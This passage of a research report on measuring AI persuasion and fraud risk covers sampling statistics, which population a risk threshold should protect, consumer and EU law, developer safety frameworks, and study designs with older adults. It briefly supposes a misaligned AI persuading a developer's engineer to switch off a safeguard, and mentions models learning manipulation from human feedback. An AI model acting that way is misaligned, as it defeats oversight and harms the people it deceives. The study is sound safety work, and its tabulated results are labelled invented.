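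Rankings of persuasiveness have been more stable. Chen, Kalla and Le tested four models on 6,157 people in November 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive on both immigration and the minimum wage, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 were in the middle, and xAI's Grok 4 was last. The ranking was less stable when the researchers separated people by their initial views. Compared with a control group, Claude changed the minds of 26% of the policy's opponents and GPT-5 changed 21%, but both changed the minds of about 12% of supporters. A study of supporters alone would therefore have found no difference between the two models. However, the margins of error are wide enough that Claude's lead among opponents may be due to chance.

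In the same experiment, the instructions affected the models' ranking at least as much as the participants did. When the researchers told the models to rely on information, Claude moved 20% of people and GPT-5 moved 11%. When they simply told the models to persuade, GPT-5 moved 20% and Claude 17%.

### What finding no victims proves

If an evaluator tests a small group of older people and the model deceives none of them, that result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

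If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent people all resist is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 30 people and a true rate of 10%, that chance is about 4%, so the result would be unlucky but possible. With a true rate of 2.3%, it would happen half the time. The usual upper limit is the rate at which the chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a test of 30 people finds no victims, the upper limit on the true rate is 9.5% at 95% confidence. In larger samples, the limit is very close to 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of people tested. Medical researchers call this shortcut the *rule of three*. With no victims among 300 people, the true rate could still be 1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a more flexible formula that allows for higher confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the limit for 30 people rises to 14%.

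The limit applies separately to each group, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age and sex in drug trials. Suppose a model deceives none of 1,000 participants, of whom 30 are over 80. The upper limit on the rate of deception is about 0.3% for people like the sample as a whole, but about 10% for people over 80. If each victim over 80 loses $20,000, the expected loss could be as high as $2,000 per person contacted in that age group. If the sample contains nobody over 80, the study sets no limit for that group.

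In Heiding and Lermen's phishing test, the absence of clicks on 70 or so emails is weak evidence that those emails were less effective than the rest. By the rule of three, their true click rate could be as high as about 4%, close to the rate for all the emails together.

The calculation also assumes that the participants are a random draw from the group and that the researchers would have noticed any harm. Testing thirty members of a computer club reveals little about people who have never used a computer. When a drug trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long. A persuasion study that ends with the conversation would count someone who decides to send the money the next morning as having resisted.

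## Which population should a risk threshold refer to?

A *capability threshold* is a level of measured ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. A threshold for deception is incomplete unless it specifies whose responses count. In the invented example of three groups, the first model deceives 3% of the whole population but 20% of Group 3, the most susceptible group. If a regulator allowed models to deceive at most 10% of people, this model would pass with the limit applied to all adults but fail with it applied to Group 3.

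The disagreement is about which people the threshold should protect, so better sampling can't settle it. An evaluation's *target population* is the group of people it should support conclusions about. There are at least four candidates: all adults, the system's actual users, the most susceptible identifiable group, and everyone, weighted by how much harm they could suffer.

### The candidates

All adults are the simplest choice. A national survey can reach most of them, the result is easy to compare between models, and nobody has to label a group as weak. The main objection is that the average can look reassuring even when a few people are severely harmed.

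The phrase "average adult" is also ambiguous. It can mean an average over all adults, which includes Group 3 in proportion to its size, or a single typical adult, who in the example belongs to Group 1 and has a 2% chance of complying. An evaluator who asks only whether the model would fool a typical adult ignores Groups 2 and 3.

A risk threshold could refer to actual users because they are the people the system talks to, and the developer has records of the conversations. In July 2026, the European Union's AI Office discussed how information on real-world use could complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. But a developer has to choose its first safeguards before it knows who the users will be. The victim of a fraud also often isn't a user, as when a fraudster who has an account phones someone who doesn't.

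Even when the people at risk are users, the result depends on whether the evaluation samples users or messages. If 990 people send a chatbot ten messages a week each and ten people send it 1,000 each, those ten would make up about 1% of a random sample of users but would have written about half of a random sample of messages.

A standard based on the most susceptible group protects the people who are least able to protect themselves. It also fits the case of a fraudster who looks for such people. American air-quality standards are a precedent, since regulators set them to protect sensitive groups such as children and people with asthma, rather than the average person.

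But an evaluator can keep narrowing "the most susceptible group", from people over 80 to those with dementia, and then to those who also live alone, and the deception rate may rise each time. Choosing the group with the highest measured rate also exaggerates the risk, because some groups will have high rates by chance. If a model deceives 5% of people in every one of 20 groups, and the evaluator tests 30 people from each, there is about a 70% chance that at least one group will have four or more people deceived, a rate of 13% or higher. The evaluator should therefore name the group before seeing the results.

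Weighting everyone by expected harm best serves the purpose of a threshold, since it accounts for both the number of victims and how badly they suffer. But the weights are very uncertain. The Federal Trade Commission estimated that older Americans lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion to fraud in 2024. Dollars are also a poor measure of suffering. A loss of $20,000 would count forty times as much as a loss of $500, even if the first victim was rich and the second could no longer pay the rent.

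### Advice, and the people who take it

Under a worst-case standard, based on the most persuadable people, ordinary advice could be classed as unacceptable, because these people are also easily persuaded of true things. If a chatbot persuades a frightened man to see a doctor, it has changed his behaviour, and it may have succeeded only because he is so persuadable.

Chatbots change many people's views without being told to. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx recruited 4,088 Americans on Prolific. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals with one of six widely used models, and the rest talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views.

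The researchers compared these changes with the results of *deliberative polls*, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues in small groups. Across 65 proposals, the chatbots tended to move people in the same direction as deliberation had. Conversations about travel showed no such pattern. This is some evidence that much of the influence was benign, although the chatbots did not narrow the spread of opinion as deliberation had.

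The objection is much weaker if a threshold counts only harmful outcomes, such as lost money or a false belief, instead of every change of mind. Some cases remain difficult, such as advice to move savings from cash into shares, which is sensible for many people but could cause heavy losses for someone who panics and sells when prices fall.

A standard built around older people might also treat them all as incompetent. For example, a cautious developer might make its chatbot refuse to discuss investments with anyone over 70. Fraud evidence gives little support for such a rule, since people over 60 are less likely than younger adults to report losing money. Age is a poor proxy for the factors that matter, such as impaired judgement or having nobody to consult.

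Using those traits directly creates another problem, because the chatbot would have to infer a user's mental condition from the conversation, an ability that a fraudster would also find valuable. Developers can avoid some of this problem by applying the safeguard to the act instead of the person. For example, a chatbot could refuse to help anyone impersonate a bank, whatever the age of the person being contacted.

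### Different harms, different people

No single population suits every kind of harm.

| Harm | Target population | What the evaluator needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Mass political influence | People who vote or might vote | How many change their vote or stay at home |
| Fraud | People whom a fraudster can reach and who have money to lose | How many pay, and how much |
| Dependence on chatbots | Heavy users | What happens over months of use |
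| Pressure on officials or AI developers' staff | A few well-informed people | Whether any of them gives way |

In an election every vote counts equally, so a small effect on many people can matter even if nobody is especially susceptible. If 1% of 10 million voters switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 200,000 votes. Akbulut and colleagues say the same of manipulation in general, where minor harm to individuals may add up to large harm to a society. A broad sample of voters is appropriate here, and the evidence that most groups respond alike to political arguments makes it more likely that such a sample will give accurate estimates.

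Campaigns to keep people from voting are an exception. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD, 2025) warned that personalised advertisements, faked messages and synthetic voice calls could discourage turnout, especially among vulnerable or marginalised groups. An average over all voters would dilute the effect of a call made only to one neighbourhood.

For fraud, the target population includes people who have never used a chatbot, as long as they have a telephone and some savings. It largely excludes people whose relatives answer their calls and manage their money, however easy they would be to deceive. Targets must both be reachable and have money to lose, which may rule out a student with few savings or a wealthy widow in a care home.

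For a companion chatbot, the threshold should refer to heavy users, including any teenagers among them. Someone who uses the chatbot for five minutes a week is unlikely to become dependent on it, so adding thousands of casual users to a study would mostly lower the average. But heavy use may be an effect of dependence as well as a cause, so a study that begins with heavy users can't by itself show why they became heavy users.

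Expert samples are right when experts are the targets. Someone might use an AI system to talk a minister into a decision, or a misaligned system might try to persuade one of its developer's engineers to switch off a safeguard. Crowdworkers are poor stand-ins for either. In Coppock's flat-tax experiment, policy professionals' opinions shifted about half as much as crowdworkers' did. The professionals' opinions might shift more in response to a technical argument that a crowdworker couldn't follow.

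Even when an evaluation tests the right experts, their average susceptibility can understate the risk, because an attacker may need to succeed with only one of them. If each of 200 engineers has an independent 1% chance of being persuaded or deceived, the attacker has a 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of succeeding with at least one.

### Consumer law

Courts and regulators have long had to decide how gullible a customer sellers must allow for. American law once came close to a worst-case standard. In *Gelb v. FTC* (1944), an appeals court upheld an order against a company that advertised its hair dye as permanent, because the dye had no effect on hair that hadn't grown yet. The judges upheld the order even though they doubted that anyone would be credulous enough to think it did.

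The Federal Trade Commission later gave up this approach. In a 1963 decision, it reasoned that the name "Danish pastry" isn't deceptive just because a few people may think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the Commission considers whether a practice is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. If a seller targets a particular audience, such as children, the elderly or the terminally ill, the Commission considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond.

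The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) takes a similar approach. Its usual reference point is the *average consumer*, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. For advertising aimed at a group, it is the average member of that group. The same applies to a clearly identifiable group of people who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could reasonably foresee the effect on them.

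This last rule suits general-purpose chatbots better than the American one does. A developer can foresee that some people with failing memories will use its chatbot, even though it doesn't aim the chatbot at them. Because the rule refers to the group's average member, evaluators also don't have to keep searching for someone more gullible.

The group still needs a sensible definition. Most people over 80 do not have dementia, so a rule based on the average person over 80 would miss those at greatest risk.

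Consumer law can't supply the number for a threshold, though. The directive's average-consumer test is explicitly not statistical, and judges may decide for themselves how that consumer would typically react. The law also developed around advertisements that were the same for everyone, while a chatbot can make a different pitch to each customer.

### Manipulation under the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, and two of its rules concern manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort someone's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and this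 must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm. It doesn't mention deceptive techniques or informed decisions, so a truthful sales pitch could break this rule if it exploited a customer's desperation over debt.

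In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the European Union amended the act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) adds bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The two rules on manipulation, which have applied since February 2025, are unchanged. The new bans start on 2 December 2026, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

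Neither rule uses the average consumer as its reference point. Article 5(1)(a) refers to a person or a group of persons, so in principle harm to one individual can be enough. Article 5(1)(b) comes closer to naming a population, but its list of vulnerabilities omits credulity, which consumer law includes. It's unclear whether loneliness would count as a social situation. Mild cognitive impairment might count as a disability, although many people who have it don't know they do.

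The Commission's guidelines also cover unintended manipulation. One example is a system that learns manipulative techniques because training on human feedback rewards them, much as happened in Williams and colleagues' experiment with "gameable" users. The guidelines make an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

In practice, the bans may apply to few cases. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, and the Commission cites their severity as a reason to interpret the rules narrowly. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are non-binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

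A laboratory study also can't easily show that a system breaks Article 5, because researchers can't ethically cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues give this as one reason for measuring milder outcomes. Their results can show that a model is able to manipulate people, but inferring that it could make someone lose a pension, rather than a one-dollar bonus, requires further argument.

### The thresholds that developers use

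The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act, describes harmful manipulation as distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". These categories fit election interference and pressure on officials well, but fraud less so. A syndicate that contacts 50,000 people to find 50 who will pay has targeted a large population in one sense, but nearly all the harm falls on those 50.

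The code requires developers to define measurable risk levels for manipulation but doesn't specify whose responses they should measure. It mentions vulnerable groups when it suggests interviews and surveys as sources of background information. It also asks for evaluations that are informative about behaviour outside the test, but its examples of how to show this are about the test environment and don't mention the choice of participants.

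Google DeepMind announced its own threshold in September 2025 in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Under the April 2026 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts", reasonably resulting in additional harm on a severe scale. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so this is a threshold for uplift. The company calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

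The manipulation threshold mentions contexts but doesn't specify the attackers or their targets. The framework's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons does specify the attackers, since it concerns help to "low to medium resourced actors". The manipulation threshold's reference to expected harm suggests that victims should count according to how much they lose, but the framework gives no figure for "severe" and no method for adding up the harm.

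The April 2026 version also introduced lower warning levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. Google DeepMind set these levels for weapons and for risks from AI research and misalignment, but not for manipulation. A model that helped fraudsters ruin a few hundred older people might therefore reach no level. When a threshold doesn't specify a population, it refers by default to the people tested, who in DeepMind's case have been crowdworkers. King writes that the company is exploring how to study situations in which users might be more susceptible, such as discussions of deeply held personal beliefs.

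OpenAI's position has changed twice. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk. The highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. That threshold refers to nearly the whole population, whereas a worst-case standard would refer to the most susceptible people. A model that could convince every person with dementia to act against their own interests, but nobody else, would fall far short of OpenAI's threshold.

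OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the list to three categories and dropped persuasion. The company said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would instead address the risk through measures such as rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even on the list of topics for further research. An AI safety researcher anonymously told Fortune (2025) that the change was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

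OpenAI returned to manipulation in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The framework defines risk levels for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It doesn't name a population of targets either. The document is a public summary, so the full version may be more detailed.

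OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before release. That makes sense for influence operations, which leave traces across many accounts. Monitoring would also mainly cover actual users, so the company could see a fraudster drafting messages without learning who received them or what those people lost.

Under the same framework, a loss of more than $1 billion from a single incident is severe harm. Older Americans who reported losing over $100,000 to fraud in 2025 lost an average of about $310,000, so about 3,200 such losses would total $1 billion. The framework doesn't specify whether thousands of separate victims of one syndicate would count as a single incident.

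A threshold could name a population in only a few words. For fraud, a developer could commit to extra safeguards if, among people over 75 who manage their own money, a model raised the share who pay a fraudster by two percentage points over a human caller. The numbers are placeholders, but an outsider could check whether a test had recruited such people.

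## Which sampling designs would give better estimates?

After choosing a target population, such as people over 75 who manage their own money, an evaluator has to find enough of its members to test. When the group is rare, most of the cost goes into finding people rather than testing them.

### How many people are enough?

Suppose a human fraudster gets 6% of people to comply and AI raises that to 12%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional test, the number of people who must receive each version is roughly

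*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and 7.85 reflects the chosen power and significance level. That gives about 350 people per version, or 700 in all. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance level for new causal claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, which would raise the 350 to about 600.

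Finding 350 members of a small group is much harder than finding 350 adults. If the group makes up 3% of adults, roughly the share of American adults with Alzheimer's dementia, an evaluator who screens adults at random must screen about 12,000 to find 350 members. Comparing two versions requires 700 members, which means screening about 23,000 adults.

Showing that AI adds more to fraud in one group than in another takes even more people. The usual estimate, cited in the back-pain trial *Do MRI findings identify patients with chronic low back pain*, is about four times the sample needed to detect an overall effect of the same size. Each group supplies only half of the data, which doubles the variance of its estimate, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. So if AI adds 9 percentage points in one group and 3 in the other, 700 people are enough to detect the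 average effect of 6 points, but detecting the 6-point difference between the groups takes about 2,800.

Larger gaps between groups take fewer people to detect. According to *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials*, the ordinary sample is generally large enough when the gap is twice the overall effect, for example if AI added 12 points in one group and nothing in the other.

The figure of 2,800 also assumes two groups of equal size. Finding 1,400 members of a 3% group requires screening about 47,000 people. A study with 1,000 members of the group and 2,300 other people would be about as precise but require screening only 33,000, because the other people are easy to find.

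### Why weights can't replace missing people

Reweighting online results costs almost nothing, but it can't replace the search for people whom the online sample misses entirely. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (2024) divides a target population into people whom the study represents well, people whom it underrepresents and people whom it doesn't represent at all. Weights can correct for the second group but not the third.

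Weighting by age can hide the absence of people with impaired judgement from a sample. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 people over 80 have impaired judgement, and that 20% of them comply with a fraudster, compared with 5% of the other 800. The true rate for the age group is 8%. If an online panel includes only unimpaired people over 80, the estimate will be 5%. Counting each of them ten times may give the age group its proper share of the total, but its estimated rate will still be 5%. Recruiting thousands more unimpaired people would reduce the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

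Statisticians call the missing condition *overlap*. It requires that every type of person in the target population have some chance of taking part, where types are defined by the characteristics that affect how people respond. Huang (2024) points out in *Overlap Violations in External Validity* that when overlap fails, neither later adjustments nor more data about the participants can fix the problem.

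Huang's example is a government programme in northern Uganda that gave grants to groups of young adults, choosing at random among applications that had passed a screening. The grants raised vocational training by an average of 337 hours per person. Reweighting the participants to resemble the region's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education lowered the estimate to 207 hours and raised its standard error from 16 to 68. But everyone in the experiment had managed to complete a grant application, so reweighting could not show how the money would have affected people who couldn't. Online panels select people in a similar way, though registering for one is easier than completing a grant application.

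In the example of people over 80, the bias formula gives an error of 0.2 × (20% − 5%), or 3 percentage points. An evaluator who doesn't know how the missing people respond can calculate how many would have to comply to change her conclusion. If her limit for this age group is 10%, the true rate exceeds it only if more than 30% of the missing people would comply. To judge whether that is plausible, Huang suggests checking how much the estimate changes when researchers leave out a group they did observe. A fraud evaluator could leave out the participants with the poorest memories, for example.

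The other remedies are to extrapolate with a statistical model or to narrow the target population to people who could have taken part. *Covariate Selection for Generalizing Experimental Results* (2019) describes both, and notes that researchers can't test whether everyone had a chance of taking part, so they have to judge this from their knowledge of the subject. Extrapolating from mild forgetfulness to dementia would be risky, because susceptibility may not change linearly with severity. Narrowing the population is safer, but it leaves open how susceptible the excluded people are, which is the most worrying question.

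### Older people on online panels

Some platforms have hardly any very old people to recruit. Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, tested US residents from six online recruitment services in 2021 and tried to spread them evenly across adult ages. They recruited nobody over 80 from Mechanical Turk, two from a filtered version of it and one from Prolific. Three market-research panels, which invite their members to particular studies, supplied between 28 and 35 each.

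Selection also gets stronger with age. Suppose a platform requires computer skills that 90% of 30-year-olds and 20% of 80-year-olds have. It can then recruit from nearly all 30-year-olds but only the most skilled fifth of 80-year-olds. If skill also protects people from fraud, comparing the two age groups on the platform will underestimate how susceptible older people are relative to younger people.

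There is some evidence of such selection. *How Do Older Adults Recruited Using MTurk Differ* (2021) compared older Mechanical Turk workers with members of the Health and Retirement Study, a national random sample of older Americans. The groups differed most in verbal fluency and analogical reasoning, with the Mechanical Turk workers doing better on both. Munger, Luca and colleagues found that every Mechanical Turk worker they recruited was above a level of digital skill that many internet users don't reach.

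Cohen and colleagues' results are more reassuring about ordinary ageing. On all six services, older people had larger vocabularies and worked more slowly than younger people, as in traditional studies. Memory declined with age on four of the six. But the study included only people who had a desktop or laptop computer, passed the attention checks and completed all the tests. Finding the usual age differences in this group doesn't make its 80-year-olds good substitutes for people with cognitive impairment.

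Munger and colleagues recommend recruiting through Facebook advertisements, which reach less skilled internet users cheaply. In a fraud study, this would remove the bias toward skilled users but might add another, because people who respond to advertisements from strangers may also be more likely to respond to fraudsters.

### National panels and people who are offline

A *probability panel* avoids some of this self-selection because its organisers choose whom to invite. AmeriSpeak, one of the largest in the United States, is run by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. According to NORC's *Technical Overview of the AmeriSpeak Panel* (2025), staff draw most households at random from address lists and invite them by post and telephone. They then pick about one in five of the households that didn't join, offer them more money and usually send an interviewer to visit them.

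The visits make a large difference, since about 6% of households join at the first stage, compared with 28% in the follow-up. A third of active households came from the follow-up, so a panel without it would have lacked many reluctant people. About 13% of recruited households have no home internet (though some use a phone to go online), and 5% of active members prefer to answer surveys by telephone. Panels that people join online miss the roughly 8% of Americans without internet access, according to APPAM's *Better Surveys Better Data* (2026).

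This quality is expensive. NORC charges $1,000 for each of the first five questions on its shared survey of 1,000 adults, and $850 for each of the next five. Ten questions therefore cost $9,250, and that price covers simple multiple-choice questions rather than a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot. A group that makes up 3% of adults would have only about 30 members in the sample. American social scientists can apply through NORC's *Time-Sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS)* for public money to run short experiments on the panel.

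It is hard to say how much more a full persuasion experiment would cost this way. Olson, Wagner and colleagues report in *Survey Costs* (2026) that survey organisations disagree even about which costs are fixed and which grow with the sample. An evaluator comparing quotes should at least check whether each includes the cost of finding people.

Probability panels still miss some of the people most relevant to fraud. AmeriSpeak covers only private households, and Pew Research Center's *2025 NPORS Methodology Statement* (2025) describes a national survey whose weights also exclude people in institutions such as care homes. Most invited households never join. NORC stops routinely inviting members who have ignored their last ten invitations, answered nothing for six months and not responded to attempts to win them back. Some of these members may have stopped answering because their memory was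 failing.

Telephone recruitment reaches people who have no computer, and it suits fraud research because many of the oldest victims lose money to callers. But *Sampling Rare Populations* (Kalton and Anderson, 1986) cites a survey of randomly dialled numbers that included too few deaf people and too few people whose chronic illness limited their activities. Many people also ignore unknown callers now. A letter followed by a home visit would reach some of them, but a visit costs far more than a call.

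### Oversampling

Oversampling a small group ensures that the sample includes enough of its members, and weighting the results keeps the overall estimate unbiased. In the invented population of three groups, 2%, 6% and 20% of people comply, and Group 3 makes up only 3% of the population. An evaluator with the budget for 1,000 participants can either recruit in proportion to the population or take about 333 from each group and weight the results. The table gives the 95% margins of error for both designs, treating the loss per victim as known.

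| | True value | Proportional sample | Equal groups, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance in Group 3 | 20% | ±14 points | ±4 points |
| Compliance overall | 3.0% | ±1.0 points | ±1.3 points |
| Loss per person contacted | $143 | ±$87 | ±$27 |

The equal sample is slightly worse at estimating overall compliance, because it includes fewer people from the large group. It is much better at estimating the loss, most of which comes from Group 3.

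This works only if the evaluator can tell who belongs to which group before testing them. Consumer records often include age, and NORC used such records to recruit about 6,000 panel members aged 50 and over. Mailing lists don't record cognitive impairment, so an evaluator might oversample places where it is common, such as retirement communities. Kalton and Anderson show that the benefit of this can be limited. Suppose 5% of a population has some condition, and 5% of the population lives in a district where half the people have it. Oversampling that district at the best rate reduces the variance of an estimate for people with the condition by only 28%, because half of them live elsewhere.

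### Screening in two stages

An evaluator can instead give many people a cheap, imperfect test and fully assess only those who do poorly. *Screening for Mild Cognitive Impairment in the Preoperative Setting* describes a 13-item telephone test, the modified Telephone Interview for Cognitive Status. In one study of volunteers, the test flagged 82.4% of people with the form of mild cognitive impairment that affects memory and cleared 87.0% of people without it.

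Suppose the test does equally well on 1,000 people over 65, of whom 158 have mild cognitive impairment, as in Northern Ireland. It would flag 130 of the 158 and miss 28, and would also flag 109 people without impairment. Finding 350 people with confirmed impairment would take about 2,700 telephone tests and 650 full assessments. At invented prices of $20 per telephone test and $400 per full assessment, the total would be about $310,000. Giving everyone a full assessment until 350 cases were found would cost about $890,000.

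Kalton and Anderson report two rules of thumb for such designs from the statistician W. Edwards Deming. The second stage should cost at least six times as much as the first, preferably far more, and the first stage should miss fewer than a quarter of the people who have the condition. Here the second stage costs 20 times as much, and the telephone test misses 28 people per 1,000, below the limit of about 40.

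Quicker tests may fail the second rule. Critics fault most tests of under five minutes for missing mild impairment, according to Kheradbin, Guadagno and colleagues (2025) in *Validation of the Quick Mild Cognitive Impairment screen*. The AD8, a three-minute questionnaire, has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 59%, according to *An Effective Test (EOmciSS) for Screening Older Adults With Mild Cognitive Impairment*. If 62 of 1,000 people had dementia, the AD8 would flag about 50 of them and about 385 people without dementia, who would make up nearly nine in ten of those flagged.

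To account for impaired people whom the test misses, an evaluator can fully assess a random one in 20 of the people who passed and count each impaired person found among them 20 times. This design still leaves out anyone who refuses the first call.

### Borrowing a cohort or a list of victims

Long-running studies of ageing have already screened their participants for dementia. *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* (2009) lists existing panels and multi-purpose surveys among the ways to reach rare groups. The Rush researchers had 82 people with dementia among the 644 who received their fake-agency letters. At the Northern Irish rate, finding that many at random would mean screening about 1,300 people over 65. A cohort also has years of test results for each person, which can reveal a decline that a single test would miss.

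Even so, dividing 82 people among three versions of an attempt leaves about 27 for each, so a fraud evaluation would need to combine several cohorts. Combining cohorts would also make the sample more diverse. Beach and colleagues, for example, built their scam ratings into a longitudinal study of 720 White, African American and Hispanic adults. The sample would still be biased towards people who volunteer for years of testing and may have come to trust callers who mention their health. Participants who feel tricked may also leave, which would damage the cohort's other research.

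Lists of known fraud victims are the cheapest way to find people who have lost money to fraud. At the estimated rate of 5.4% of older adults a year, finding 350 recent victims by random screening would take about 6,500 interviews, while a consumer agency could write to people who had complained. But a sample of victims can't show how common susceptibility is, because everyone in it has already been deceived once. They may also have become warier since, or ended up on lists that fraudsters share.

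Few fraud victims complain, and those who do may differ from the rest. Kalton and Anderson describe combining an incomplete list with a second sample from the general population. In a fraud study, the list would contain victims who had complained, and the evaluator would ask everyone in the general sample whether they had complained about fraud. She could then weight the listed victims down to their share of the population. The study would still include few victims who never complained, because they would come only from the general sample.

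### A design for a fraud evaluation

No single method reaches everyone, so an evaluation should combine several. The evaluation proposed here covers adults who live in private households, have a telephone and control some money. It divides them into four strata, each with a sample large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in compliance from a plausible starting rate.

| Stratum | Main source | AI | Human-written | No attempt | Doubling it can detect |
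|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 64 | Probability panel | 1,150 | 1,150 | 100 | 2% to 4% |
| 65 to 74, unimpaired | Probability panel and telephone | 1,150 | 1,150 | 100 | 2% to 4% |
| 75 and over, unimpaired | Telephone and home visits | 750 | 750 | 100 | 3% to 6% |
| 65 and over, mild cognitive impairment | Ageing cohorts and two-stage screening | 350 | 350 | 100 | 6% to 12% |

The total is 7,200 people, fewer than the 10,101 in Google DeepMind's study, but they would be much harder to recruit. Filling the last stratum entirely through two-stage screening would take about 6,100 telephone tests and 1,500 full assessments, which would cost about $700,000 at the invented prices. The telephone tests would also find many of the unimpaired older people. Researchers could also test a sample of known victims and report those results separately. An ethics board would need to approve all of this.

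Within each stratum, researchers randomly assign participants to an AI or a human version of the call. In the AI version, a model conducts the conversation. In the human version, the same synthetic voice reads a script written by experienced telephone sellers or fraud investigators, with answers to common objections. Both versions use the same cover story and request. At least 20 people should write scripts so that one unusually good or bad writer doesn't distort the comparison. A live fraudster could adapt better than a script, so this design may overstate AI's advantage over the best human callers.

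People in the third arm receive an ordinary call about the study. This arm measures how many people give their details to any polite caller.

The main outcome is compliance per contact, which is the share of everyone assigned to a version who gives the information or makes the mock payment. Compliance per engagement counts only those who reply or stay on the line. The evaluator should report both but treat the second more cautiously. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the moment of contact, but the people who engage might not be comparable, because the model's opening words might attract people who are more trusting than those the script attracts. The evaluator should keep recording for two weeks and make a second request after the first, since the largest losses often come from repeated payments.

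The results might look like this, though all the numbers are invented. In each pair of percentages, the first is the share who engage and the second is the share of those who then pay.

| Stratum | Share of population | Human-written | AI | Extra victims per 1,000 contacted | Loss per victim | Extra loss per 1,000 contacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 64 | 80% | 20%, 10% | 25%, 16% | 20 | $500 | $10,000 |
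| 65 to 74 | 10% | 20%, 10% | 20%, 20% | 20 | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| 75 and over | 5% | 30%, 10% | 30%, 20% | 30 | $5,000 | $150,000 |
| Mild impairment | 5% | 24%, 25% | 30%, 40% | 60 | $10,000 | $600,000 |
| Everyone, weighted | 100% | | | 22.5 | | $49,500 |

People with mild impairment account for 13% of the extra victims and 61% of the extra losses. Regulators could use the same table whether they are concerned with the number of victims or the amount of money lost.

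An experiment with mock payments can't measure the loss per victim, so the evaluator would have to take it from complaint data. She should use the mean, not the median, because a few very large losses make up most of the total. Complaint data are unreliable for those large losses, so she should give a low and a high estimate.

Even a study this large could easily miss a difference in AI's effect between groups. In the invented results, AI adds 6 percentage points among people with mild impairment and 2 among those under 65. The study would detect each effect 80% of the time, but the 4-point difference between them only about 40% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 1,050 people with mild impairment in each of the two main arms, three times as many as in the current design. The study also leaves out people in care homes and has no stratum for people with dementia.

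### The minimum for an online study

A developer who can afford only an online panel can still choose a better one. In Cohen and colleagues' comparison, the market-research panels supplied far more people over 80 than the crowdworking platforms did. But panel members did worse than crowdworkers on the cognitive tests. They may be closer to the general public, or they may have tried less hard.

The developer should then publish the number of participants in each age band, not just their average age, with separate counts for people over 65, 75 and 80. It should publish participants' education and experience with AI too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends defining who counts as screened, enrolled, completed and analysed, and reporting every exclusion with its reason.

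The developer should also report exclusions by age, and results with and without the excluded people. *Comparing Data Collected on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to National Surveys* (2022) found that quality checks generally made Mechanical Turk samples more representative, although differences in health remained.

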